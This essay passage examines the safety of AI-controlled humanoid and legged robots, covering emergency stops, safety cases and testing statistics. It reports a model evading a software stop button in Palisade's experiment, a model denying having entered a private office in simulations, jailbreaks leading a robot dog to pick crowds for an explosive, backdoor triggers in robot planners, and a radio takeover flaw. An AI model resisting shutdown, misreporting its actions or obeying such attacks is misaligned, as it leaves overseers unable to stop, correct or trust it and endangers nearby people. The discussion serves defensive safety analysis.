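The button in Palisade's experiment was vulnerable because it acted through software that the model could change. A factory-style emergency stop acts on a separate safety controller or cuts the power, and the AI has no access to either, so it couldn't block the stop by rewriting code. This is a good safeguard against an AI that refuses to be switched off, and it works even if nobody understands why the AI resists.

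But somebody still has to notice that the robot needs stopping. That is difficult when the robot has given someone the wrong tablet, and more difficult if the AI gives a false account of what it did. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The person also has to reach the stop button. A model trying to finish an errand could keep the robot moving away, or stand it with the button against a wall. A wireless pendant would help, as long as the signal gets through. If the faulty model also keeps a two-legged robot upright, a controlled stop still depends on that model.

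Stopping the robot doesn't undo what it has done, so a stove that it lit stays on. When somebody restarts the robot, the model may return to the same errand. To accept correction, the model has to change what it does next, and pressing a button can't make it do that. The owner can only keep the robot switched off until someone has fixed the model. Where several robots work as a team, as Gemini Robotics 2 allows, another robot might finish the job, so a stop may need to cover the whole team.

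### When someone else gives the orders

An outsider doesn't need to break into a robot if its AI will do dangerous things for anyone who asks. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and received five plainly hazardous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty came from one model refusing one task, and all the other combinations of model and task produced only two. If every model attempted every task equally often, that one model refused this task every time.

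*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four of the RoboHarm instructions to six models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. A human shape is an obvious warning sign, but a model has much less evidence of harm when an instruction resembles an ordinary chore, such as giving someone their tablets a second time.

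A harmful order may also come from someone authorized to use the robot. A password that keeps strangers out doesn't protect someone from an abusive partner who knows it. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes tests of AI models, some based on FBI reports of abuse through technology, such as stalking. Every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

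Models that refuse a direct order may carry out a disguised version of it. Getting them to do so is called jailbreaking. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a program that automates this. It succeeded every time against three robotic systems, including Unitree's Go2 robot dog. In later tests by Barez and colleagues, AI-controlled robots easily rejected an order to hit someone, but when the researchers disguised their requests, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive.

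Some newer models resist jailbreaks much better. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, DeepMind's own model. That would probably stop a casual attacker, but a determined one can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. They could also make those attempts on their own robot, then use any that worked to attack other robots with the same model.

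An attacker can also tamper with a robot's model before the robot reaches its owner, so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, then does what the attacker wants. *MuTRAP* (2025) demonstrated this on several models that plan a robot's tasks, and also on a real robot. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) studies a version in which the trigger is an internal state of the robot, so the attacker may not have to be nearby to set it off.

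Ordinary testing is poor at finding such triggers. *StepTrigger* (2026), a similar study of legged robots, notes that standard validation may miss them because the model works normally when the trigger is absent. Ten thousand hours of safe operation are no evidence against a trigger that never came up then. But to plant a trigger, an attacker needs a way to tamper with the model or its training data. The experiments show that a dishonest or careless supplier could let a trigger through, but they are not evidence that any robot on the market contains one.

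Jailbreaks and hidden triggers don't affect a separate safety controller, so its speed limits and stops still work. They may not work if an intruder takes over the robot's computer. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within short radio range take full control of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid and the Go2. A compromised robot could then automatically infect others nearby. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

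An intruder with that degree of control can bypass the AI and command the motors, so what the AI would refuse no longer matters. The speed limits keep working only if they run on separate hardware that the intruder can't change.

### When many robots fail at once

If an infection can spread from one robot to the next, a single failure might hurt a great many people. The argument for harm on a large scale goes like this:

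1. Many robots run the same model.
2. They get their software updates through the same channel.
3. One flaw or one intruder can therefore affect all of them at once.
4. The robots don't need people to act for them, so nobody has to agree to the harm.
5. They can do a great deal of it before anyone stops them.

Robots from the same manufacturer already largely share a model, and robots from different manufacturers may come to share one too. Parada reports that a version of Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A company can therefore build on someone else's model with little time and data, but its robots will inherit any flaws along with the skills. For now, the many companies that make humanoids do not all use the same model.

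**Shared updates.** Manufacturers usually update all their connected products remotely, so even an honest mistake can disable many of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A robot maker can reduce this danger by sending each update to 1% of its robots and waiting a week before updating the rest. That would catch an update that makes robots fall over, but not one with a hidden trigger set for next year. It also wouldn't stop a manufacturer from misusing its own update system, or a government from forcing it to, which is one of the concerns behind US restrictions on Chinese robots.

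Manufacturers also use updates to repair flaws like Unitree's, so cutting robots off from them isn't clearly safer. A better approach is to test how a robot behaves after an upgrade, as *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) proposes, and how it responds when a person overrides it.

A flaw shared by every robot in a fleet can make them all fail at once. Suppose that each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, the fleet has a perfect safety record for an average of 27 years, and then all 10,000 robots fail together. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases.

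Independent safety controllers are the best protection here, because a flaw in the shared model doesn't affect them. They lose much of their value if the manufacturer can reprogram them remotely, since someone who broke into the update channel could then remove the speed limits from every robot at once. Manufacturers could prevent this by locking the safety settings until someone plugs a cable into the robot or turns a key on it. Fixing bugs in the safety controller would then be slower and more expensive, but a controller simple enough to trust shouldn't need many fixes.

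Robots could remove the need for people in large-scale violence, which in the long run is probably the most worrying step. Such violence has always needed many people to take part, and some of them refuse, desert or warn the victims. Robots might not do any of these things. An AI could in principle refuse too, but the RoboHarm results aren't encouraging, and whoever controls the updates could replace the model with a more compliant one. So far, robots have only partly removed the need for people, because many humanoids still rely on teleoperation and all of them need people to maintain them.

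**The robots would have to do great harm before anyone stopped them.** This step is the weakest today because strong mobile robots are still rare and most industrial robots are fixed in place. If 10,000 strong mobile robots turned dangerous at the same moment, one in ten had a person within reach, and one in ten of those injured that person, 100 people would be hurt. That would be terrible, but it wouldn't threaten a whole society. With 10 million household robots, the same assumptions give 100,000 injuries.

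A long attack would end when the robots' batteries ran out. Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, so people could shut themselves in and turn off the power to the chargers. A few humanoids can already change their own batteries, but they would soon run out of charged ones. Limited battery life doesn't protect anyone in the first minute, when a robot that is already beside someone can do most of its damage.

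Clumsiness also limits what a robot can do. Gemini Robotics 2 picked things up from the floor in 45.7% of attempts and screwed in a light bulb in 36%, according to DeepMind's figures, which Utomo lists. A five-step plan whose steps each work three times out of four succeeds less than a quarter of the time. So elaborate sabotage would mostly fail, although a robot needs little skill to push someone down the stairs. This limit is also temporary, because customers are paying for better hands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more dexterous successor to Gemini Robotics 2 in November, and EconoTimes reports a 96% success rate for picking and packing in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz.

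Stop buttons on the robots themselves should be a more durable defence. If each button is wired to its robot's own safety controller, an intruder can't disable them all from a distance. But a button only works if someone nearby is awake and able to press it, and at night a frail person who lives alone may not be. A charging dock that physically locks the robot in place overnight would cover those hours, provided that only a person can open the lock.

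## What a safety case for a powerful robot must argue

The fifth premise is that evidence shows every other part of the argument holds under the robot's actual operating conditions. A locked dock or a separate speed limiter, for example, protects people only if it works in the building where the robot is used. Engineers present this evidence and the argument built on it in a safety case.

Robot makers mention risk assessments, test reports and certificates more often than safety cases. Suppose a warehouse wants a 70-kilogram humanoid to move boxes. A risk assessment lists what could go wrong and what the warehouse will do about it. A test report might record that the robot stopped within 1.3 seconds in 200 trials. A certificate records that an independent body found that the safety controller meets a named standard. These documents are useful, but they don't explain why anyone should conclude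 that workers in this warehouse will be safe. The robot may have carried nothing in the trials, and the controller's certificate doesn't cover the legs. A safety case has to use this evidence to argue that the workers will be safe, and state what each piece of evidence assumes.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the form of these arguments to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Data support a claim, and a warrant is the reason they do. The 200 stops are data for the claim that the robot will stop in time at work. The warrant might be that the trials included the heaviest box and the worst moment in a stride. Toulmin also included rebuttals, which are conditions that would make the claim false, such as a wet floor. The evidence makes the conclusion probable but not certain. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until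 evidence can support each one directly.

### From oil platforms to learning machines

Safety cases grew out of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974. The best known is the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) says the inquiry into the fire made 106 recommendations, the first of which was to make operators submit a safety case for every installation. Britain put this into law for offshore platforms in 1992 and extended the idea to railways in 1994. The British armed forces followed in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

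Under these rules, the operator must explain why its own installation is safe, and fitting the prescribed equipment is not enough. This approach suits new kinds of machines, because nobody has yet written a list of required equipment for them.

UL 4600 is an American standard that applies the safety case to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It doesn't prescribe technology. UL explains that a vehicle needs no particular sensor, but its safety case must credibly argue that it will detect the relevant objects with the sensors it has. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but leaves most of information security to a separate plan. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included long lists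 of prompts for cars but did not specifically attempt to do the same for other machines. A maker of humanoid robots could use the framework but would have to work out for itself the hazards of a robot falling over.

The University of York's AMLAS method deals with components that learn from data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages. For a network that detects people in an aisle, the developer would:

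1. define the detector's role in this robot and this aisle;
2. turn that into measurable requirements, such as the share of people it may miss at 10 metres;
3. show that the training and test images represent the aisle;
4. justify how the network learned from them;
5. test it on images it has never seen;
6. check that it still meets the requirements inside the working robot.

This is a lot of work for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete published safety case for a pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system, reports that the process produced 34 separate items of evidence. AMLAS was also written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their primary concern. The model that chooses a humanoid's movements is much closer to a language model than to a detector, so engineers lack a comparable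 method for arguing that it is safe.

A companion method from York covers the whole machine. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires an argument that the robot is safe within its defined operating conditions and another that it stays safe outside them.

### A case for one warehouse aisle

Suppose the humanoid works in an aisle that people also use. The top claim is that *this robot is acceptably safe to move boxes in this aisle*, under these operating conditions:

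- The robot weighs 70 kilograms, has a stated set of hardware and software, and walks at up to 1 metre a second.
- It moves closed cardboard boxes of up to 15 kilograms between a cart and the shelves.
- The aisle is 40 metres long, flat, dry and well lit, and people can enter it only at the ends.
- Only trained adult staff enter, on foot.

"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. British practice is to reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous machine as from an ordinary one, so a robot no more dangerous than a forklift might still not count as acceptably safe.

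The designers' plan is to keep people at a distance. When scanners detect somebody within 5 metres, the robot halts, kneels and locks its joints. The top claim then depends on six narrower ones:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact.** Nobody comes within reach of the robot, or of its fall, while it is on its feet. | Measured times for halting and kneeling with the heaviest box; a map of what the scanners cover | A worker comes round the end of the aisle 3 metres from the walking robot. |
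| **Stopping.** The robot can halt, kneel and lock its joints from any point in its work. | Simulated stops from thousands of moments in the task, with a sample repeated on the real robot | The robot falls when a stop arrives while it is lifting a box from a low shelf. |
| **Reliability.** The chain from scanner to locked joints has less than one dangerous failure per million hours (PL d). | Failure rates for every part; an analysis of shared causes; trials with deliberately broken parts | One loose connector disables both channels. |
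| **AI behaviour.** The robot model can't block a stop or leave a serious hazard behind. | Separate hardware for the safety functions; trials with the worst commands that engineers can devise; inspection of thousands of shelved boxes | A box left overhanging a shelf falls on somebody an hour later. |
| **Security.** Nobody can take over the robot or change its safety settings from a distance. | Attempted break-ins by outside specialists; settings that change only with a physical key | A tester raises the speed limit by radio. |
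| **Leaving the conditions.** The robot notices when a condition no longer holds, and kneels. | Trials with spilled oil, failed lamps and blocked scanners | The robot walks on across a wet patch. |

The top claim is true only if all six are true. If engineers were 95% sure of each one, and their doubts were independent, they would be only about 74% sure that all six were true.

Statistics determine how many trials each claim needs, but arithmetic can rule out some claims before anyone runs a trial. The plan's 5 metres comes from the earlier calculation for a robot that takes 1.3 seconds to halt and might fall 1.7 metres. But this robot is still standing after those 1.3 seconds, so it can still fall. If it needs another three seconds to kneel, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers another 4.8 metres, so the robot has to begin its stop when the person is about 10 metres away.

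Even 10 metres doesn't help if the robot is near the end of the aisle, because someone can come round the corner much closer than that. The robot could stay 10 metres from both ends, but then it could work only in the middle 20 metres.

It is better to put a gate at each end of the aisle that unlocks only after the robot has knelt and locked its joints, so that people and the robot take turns. If staff go in ten times an hour for two minutes each time, the robot loses a third of its working time, but it can use the whole aisle again when it works.

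The gates also make it possible to complete the reliability claim in the table. The original plan couldn't support that claim because Ding and colleagues found no way to give a humanoid's balancing software a failure rate. With the gates, the robot can fall any number of times without hurting anybody, provided that the gates and shelves can withstand it. Safety now depends on the locks and on the sensors that confirm that the robot is down, instead of on the balancing software. These locks and sensors are simple enough for ordinary reliability calculations. Where software is simple enough, engineers can also use mathematical proof as evidence, the approach taken in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026).

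With the new design, somebody might shut the gate and restart the robot while a colleague is still inside. Many of the factory deaths happened in much this way. To prevent this, each person who enters could take a key from a panel at the gate, and the robot could stay shut down until every key was back. But the robot's maker can't show that staff will use the keys properly. Hawkins calls this part of the case an operational argument. Some of its evidence, such as training records and audits, doesn't exist until the robot is at work, so the warehouse has to supply it.

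A finding can weaken a safety case without showing that any claim in it is false. If the robot falls during a stop, the fall directly contradicts the claim that it can stop safely. But if every trial took place on a new floor with unusually good grip, the robot may still stop safely on the warehouse's worn concrete, though the trials give little reason to think so.

### What reopens a case

A safety case holds only for the robot, place and task that it describes. When something changes, Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, recommend first tracing the damage, by finding every claim that relied on the thing that changed, and then repairing it. A repair can damage other claims, so this may take several rounds. In the warehouse, any of these changes would void at least part of the case:

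- *A new gripper.* If suction cups replace clamps, a power cut makes the robot drop a box that it used to keep hold of. The cups also change the weight at the ends of the arms, so the old stopping trials no longer count.
- *A software update.* New balancing software reopens the stopping claim. A new robot model reopens the claim about AI behaviour but may leave the others alone, if the safety functions run on hardware that it can't affect.
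- *A new site.* The next warehouse may have a sloping floor, a gap halfway along the shelves, or agency workers who have had no training.
- *A new task.* If the robot starts opening boxes with a knife, a passer-by can cut themselves on it even when it is kneeling with its joints locked.

A safety case can also become invalid because people change their behavior, even if the machine stays the same. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, which would invalidate a safety argument that relies on them to react. Warehouse staff who get tired of waiting for the robot to kneel might likewise start propping the gate open or keeping a key in their pocket.

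After a change, engineers may find that the argument is still strong enough and that they don't need to start again. Hawkins advises them to record why and have somebody else review the decision. Until they know whether the argument is still strong enough, the warehouse may have to restrict the robot's work or stop it.

### Robots sold for any task

Since 2025, ISO's standard for industrial robots has based safety on the particular application, while developers are trying to sell one AI model for many robot bodies and tasks. In *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, Reichwein (2026), a company founder with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that the gap between the standard and this practice is growing. Reichwein notes that Google DeepMind runs one version of Gemini Robotics 2 on a humanoid with either of two types of hand, and on a fixed pair of arms. Each combination exerts different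 forces, can trap fingers in different places and fails in different ways. Developers can move the model to a new body within hours, but the evidence about stopping times and pinch points applies only to the old body.

Robot makers say the same about their own products. The first heading in Epson's *The Secret to Safer Automation?* (2026) is "No robot is inherently safe on its own."

The best reply is that nobody can write a separate safety case for every kitchen. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that proving a household robot safe in every possible situation is impractical, and that simulation alone can badly underestimate the risk. They propose proving that its overall risk is below a set threshold:

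E[*f*(*x*)] < θ.

Here *x* is a situation drawn at random from those the robot will meet, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the robot fails dangerously in it and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the highest failure rate that society will accept. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Countries already treat cars somewhat like this, approving each model once for all their roads rather than street by street.

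An average injury rate can mislead because it depends on where the robots are used. Suppose a fleet spends 99% of its time in warehouses, where it injures one person per 100 million hours, and 1% in homes, where it injures one per million. The average is about one injury per 50 million hours, which may look acceptable even though the rate in homes is 50 times higher than that. If the company then sells mostly to homes, the average gets much worse although the robot hasn't changed. The proposal also doesn't cover security, and an intruder may deliberately choose situations where the robot is more likely to hurt someone.

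A separate threshold for each kind of place and each group of people would deal with the first problem. The safety case would then depend again on where the robot is used and who is around it, but one case could cover thousands of similar kitchens.

Engineers can also reuse parts of a case. *ACCESS* (2024) describes safety cases built from modules, with a "contract" that binds one module to another. A manufacturer could show once that its humanoid, carrying up to 15 kilograms, kneels safely on any dry floor that slopes less than 2 degrees. Each warehouse would then only have to show that its floor and boxes meet those conditions.

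Some safety claims probably transfer between robots better than others. A measured stopping time applies only to one body carrying one load. A model's judgement that it shouldn't hand a toddler a knife depends little on which robot hand it controls, so tests of judgement on one robot should provide some evidence about the next. The new robot still needs its own tests, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that models which behaved well in writing often failed once they controlled a simulated body.

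### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that this invites confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. According to Hawkins, she also criticizes companies for often writing the case after they have finished the design, when flaws are expensive to fix, and for treating it as paperwork. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) likewise notes that engineers sometimes draw the argument diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

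The worst example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds without involving anyone from the base that flew the aircraft. They left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the plane. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases of the time as self-fulfilling prophecies, because they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to examine what might make it unsafe.

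A robot maker could do the same. Suppose its humanoid falls twice in 500 stopping trials, both times on a rubber floor, and the team adds "no rubber floors" to the operating conditions. This may be reasonable, since operating conditions exist to rule out places where the robot isn't safe, but a team could also produce a flawless record by ruling out every floor on which its robot fell.

One remedy is Hawkins's method, in which the people writing the safety case stop at each level of the argument and ask what could show that it is wrong. They then have to rebut the doubt, change the design, find more evidence or plan to watch for the problem in use. Hawkins tries this on an imaginary insulin pump whose hazard list covers high blood sugar, low blood sugar and infection. Looking for doubts turns up reports of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, which the list had missed. The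 warehouse gates came from the same kind of question. The weakness is that the writers are still questioning their own work, and Hawkins acknowledges that independent developers have yet to assess the method.

Independent reviewers can bring in failures from elsewhere and notice unstated assumptions in the safety case. A reviewer would want to know why the robot fell on the rubber floor. If the floor's high grip caused the fall, the robot might also fall on clean, dry concrete.

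The third safeguard is to keep checking the case after the robot starts work. Serious injuries should be far too rare to be a useful signal, so the warehouse would count warning signs tied to particular claims, such as gates propped open, falls per thousand hours, or boxes left overhanging a shelf. It should set the limits beforehand so that nobody can explain away a breach afterwards. If the case assumes at most one fall a month and the robot falls three times in a week, the warehouse stops the work.

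These measures reduce the bias but probably can't remove it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that the criticism is credible, but reject the claim that companies only write safety cases at the end of development. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving the equipment's operators a major part in writing them.

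The bias remains when a company publishes a certificate and a video instead of a safety case, and it is harder to spot because outsiders can't see which floors the company left out. Companies therefore have good reason to publish the argument along with its weak points, but no developer appears to have done so for a humanoid or other legged robot. Reichwein says a public safety case for humanoids working around unprotected people is one of the things that would prove the essay's thesis wrong.

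The nearest example of such a safety case may be at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, which uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot for inspections. British nuclear sites have to produce safety cases, so one probably covers Spot's work there. The government's account, *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*, mentions "assurance processes" but doesn't include the safety argument.

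## How much testing would be enough

A humanoid that stops correctly in all 200 of its trials could still fail often in use. A robot that fails one stop in 67 would get through 200 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. If it had to stop for people ten times an hour, it would fail about every seven hours. A safety case needs enough trials to rule out unacceptable failure rates, and for rare, serious harm that number can be very large.

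### The rule of three

If events happen at a constant average rate, engineers who see none in *n* hours can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no events in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which is about 5% when λ is 3/*n* and lower at any higher rate. The rule also works for separate trials, so 200 successful stops without a failure show only, with the same confidence, that the robot fails less than 1.5% of the time.

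One event raises the limit to about 4.7/*n* and two raise it to 6.3/*n*, so a single accident doesn't make a record worthless.

Confirming even ordinary industrial reliability takes a long record. A stop rated PL d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, and confirming that by running the robot would take 3 million hours without such a failure. For switches and brakes, engineers can instead calculate the failure rate from tests of the parts, but that doesn't work for a neural network. To confirm that a person detector misses at most one person in 10 million, engineers would have to check 30 million encounters and find no misses.

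### What 65,000 hours can show

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for its humanoid, Digit. In *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, Demaitre (2026) relays the claim that the robot worked safely and reliably in that time, but gives no count of injuries. If nobody was seriously injured, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/65,000 per hour (about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵), or one serious injury every 22,000 hours.

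This rules out a very dangerous robot. One that seriously injured somebody an average of once every 10,000 hours would have had only about a 0.2% chance of injuring nobody seriously during the test. But 10,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year could seriously injure 1,800 people a year without exceeding the limit. The true figure may be far lower, but the test hours alone aren't enough to establish that.

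American workplaces offer some rates for comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) counted 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* estimates that 3.95 million injuries among 162 million workers needed medical attention that year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the rates and the hours needed to match them are:

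| Harm to a worker | Rate per hour | Hours needed with no such harm |
|---|---|---|
| Injury needing medical attention | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 250,000 |
| Death from any work injury | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |
| Death from running powered equipment | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 billion |

Even the first row requires nearly four times as many hours as Agility's Digit has run. Showing that Digit matches the overall death rate would take about 2,800 times as many.

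The overall death rate is also a lenient target because it includes road crashes, falls from roofs and drug overdoses at work. If a robot killed people at that rate, a worker who spent every shift beside it could face twice the usual risk of dying at work. The last row is closer to the kind of harm a robot does, but testing against it would take billions of hours, which no company will collect before it sells a robot.

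A robot that only just meets the target will also probably fail the test. If it kills at exactly the overall rate, it should cause about three deaths in 180 million hours. A robot ten times safer than the target would have a 74% chance of completing those hours without a death.

### Hours that don't carry over

The rule of three is valid only if future hours of operation resemble the recorded ones. Most of Agility's recorded hours don't resemble work beside people, because earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal.

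Suppose that people were within Digit's reach for one hour in every thousand. The company would then have only 65 hours of evidence about how safe the robot is at that distance, and by the rule of three, the rate of serious injury could still be as high as one every 22 hours that someone is within reach. A robot that fell over every 50 hours could have fallen 1,300 times in its enclosure over the full 65,000 hours without touching anyone. A published count of falls would therefore be better evidence about Digit's safety beside people than a count of injuries.

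The robot may change too. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes Digit 5 as a substantial redesign with new legs. Its safety system is also new, so experience with older models is weak evidence about how often Digit 5 will fall or fail to detect a person.

A software update can have the same effect, even if the hardware stays the same. If a company runs 100 robots for 4,000 hours a year each and replaces the model that controls them every month, each version runs for about 33,000 hours across the fleet. Even if nobody is ever hurt, the upper limit on the current version's injury rate never falls below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, however many years the company keeps going.

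Test hours from before an update still count as evidence about any part that the update can't affect, such as a separate safety controller. They are much weaker evidence about a retrained robot model, because training on a new task can change how the model performs an old one.

Many hours of testing in similar places are also weaker evidence than the total suggests. Ten thousand robots can accumulate 65,000 hours in a single working day, but those hours don't show how the robots behave in winter or when their brakes are three years old. Testing for longer in nine warehouses with dry floors doesn't show how the robots behave on wet floors either.

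### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers have other evidence besides operating hours, and each kind answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | The robot can do the task | How often it fails, including in takes that nobody published |
| Component test | How often a switch, brake or sensor fails | Design mistakes, and whether the parts work together |
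| Instrumented impact test | The force and pressure of a particular blow | How often such a blow will happen, and its effect on bodies unlike the dummy |
| Fault injection (breaking something on purpose) | Whether the robot copes with that fault | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Behaviour in millions of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
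| Adversarial testing | A particular weakness exists | How many others remain, and how often they would matter |
| Supervised pilot | Behaviour around real people in a real building | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Field record | How often people actually get hurt | Other places, later versions and very rare harm |

Demonstrations are the weakest evidence and the easiest to find. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about the rare, messy situations that decide whether a robot is safe around people. A robot that gets 99% of its movements right will complete a 100-movement routine without a mistake 37% of the time, so filming a flawless demonstration should take about three attempts. Over a working day of 10,000 movements, the same robot would make 100 mistakes,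 as Rachman and colleagues calculated.

Adversarial testing is meant to find failures so that engineers can fix them, and one clear failure may be enough to disprove a safety claim. But if testers find nothing in a month, the robot may be safe, or they may not have thought of the situations in which it fails. Their results also can't be used to estimate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use, because they choose the situations they think most likely to cause trouble.

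In a supervised pilot, the company should count every time the supervisor steps in. Suppose a supervisor presses the stop button 40 times in 2,000 hours and nobody is hurt. The rule of three would put the injury rate below one per 670 hours, but only with the supervisor there. To estimate the rate without a supervisor, engineers have to replay each of the 40 stops and judge whether the robot would have hit someone. They should include stops the supervisor now thinks were unnecessary, since supervisors can be wrong.

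Combining impact tests with operating data can greatly reduce the number of hours a safety case needs. Suppose a light, padded robot bumps into someone once in 1,000 hours, and impact tests show that no bump at its top speed exceeds the pain limits for the people around it. The company can measure the rate of bumps in a few thousand hours. It doesn't need 180 million hours to show that bumps rarely kill, provided that something reliable enforces the speed limit and the robot isn't carrying a knife. Impact tests can't set a similar limit on the harm a 129-kilogram humanoid might do by falling on a person, so its maker has to show that falls near people are extremely rare.

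### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a company can measure them sooner. Suppose a robot, while moving, comes within 75 centimetres of a person once in 10 hours, within 50 centimetres once in 100 hours, and within 25 centimetres once in 1,000 hours. If the pattern continues, the robot will touch someone about once in 10,000 hours. The company could make this estimate from a few thousand hours of records.

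A more careful version of this idea is extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from shorter records. In road safety, for example, researchers record the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. A time below zero would mean a crash, so they fit a curve to the shortest times recorded and use it to estimate how often crashes would happen.

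He and colleagues caution that the mathematical assumptions often don't hold in practice, and that errors in fitting the curve can distort the answer. With robots, near misses and injuries can also have different causes, which is a more basic problem.

 

A curve fitted to near misses describes collisions caused by detecting a person late, because a robot with that fault will pass too close many times before it hits anyone. The curve may leave out collisions caused by failing to detect a person at all. In that case nothing makes the robot slow down or turn away, so there may be no near misses first.

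### Making rare events common

Simulation lets engineers test a rare event as often as they like. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot in one encounter out of 10,000. If engineers simulate 10,000 encounters at that rate, they will see about one running child. With importance sampling, they put a running child in one encounter out of ten, which gives them about 1,000, and correct for the higher rate afterwards. If the robot hits 20 of these 1,000 children, its collision rate with running children is 2%. Multiplying this by the original rate of one in 10,000 gives two such collisions per million encounters.

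Splitting is another method that He and colleagues list. Engineers run the simulation until the situation becomes slightly dangerous, then start many new runs from there, and repeat this as the danger grows. If the third stage is a collision, and one run in 100 reaches each stage from the previous starting point, the overall chance of a collision is one in a million. A few thousand runs can give a rough estimate of that chance.

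Both methods depend on knowing how common the rare event is. If children run in front of the robot ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimate is ten times too low. The methods also can't find an event the simulator doesn't contain, such as a mirror making the robot see an empty hallway where there is a person.

### Starting with what engineers already know

Engineers start with some knowledge of the machine. They may have tested the brakes, checked the software and used the same safety controller in an older machine. Bayesian statistics combines this prior knowledge with the test results. Engineers using a conservative Bayesian method state only one modest belief and make the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

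Suppose they are confident to a degree *p* that the rate of fatal injuries is no higher than λ₀, and the target is a higher rate, λ₁. The least favourable assumption is that the robot is only just as good as they believe if they are right, and only just misses the target if they are wrong. After *n* hours without a death, their confidence that it meets the target is

*p*e^(−λ₀*n*) / [*p*e^(−λ₀*n*) + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ₁*n*)].

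If the target is the overall American death rate at work, engineers who start out 90% sure that their robot is ten times safer than that reach 95% confidence after about 50 million hours, instead of 180 million. If they start out 74% sure, which was the total for the warehouse case with six claims, they need about 130 million.

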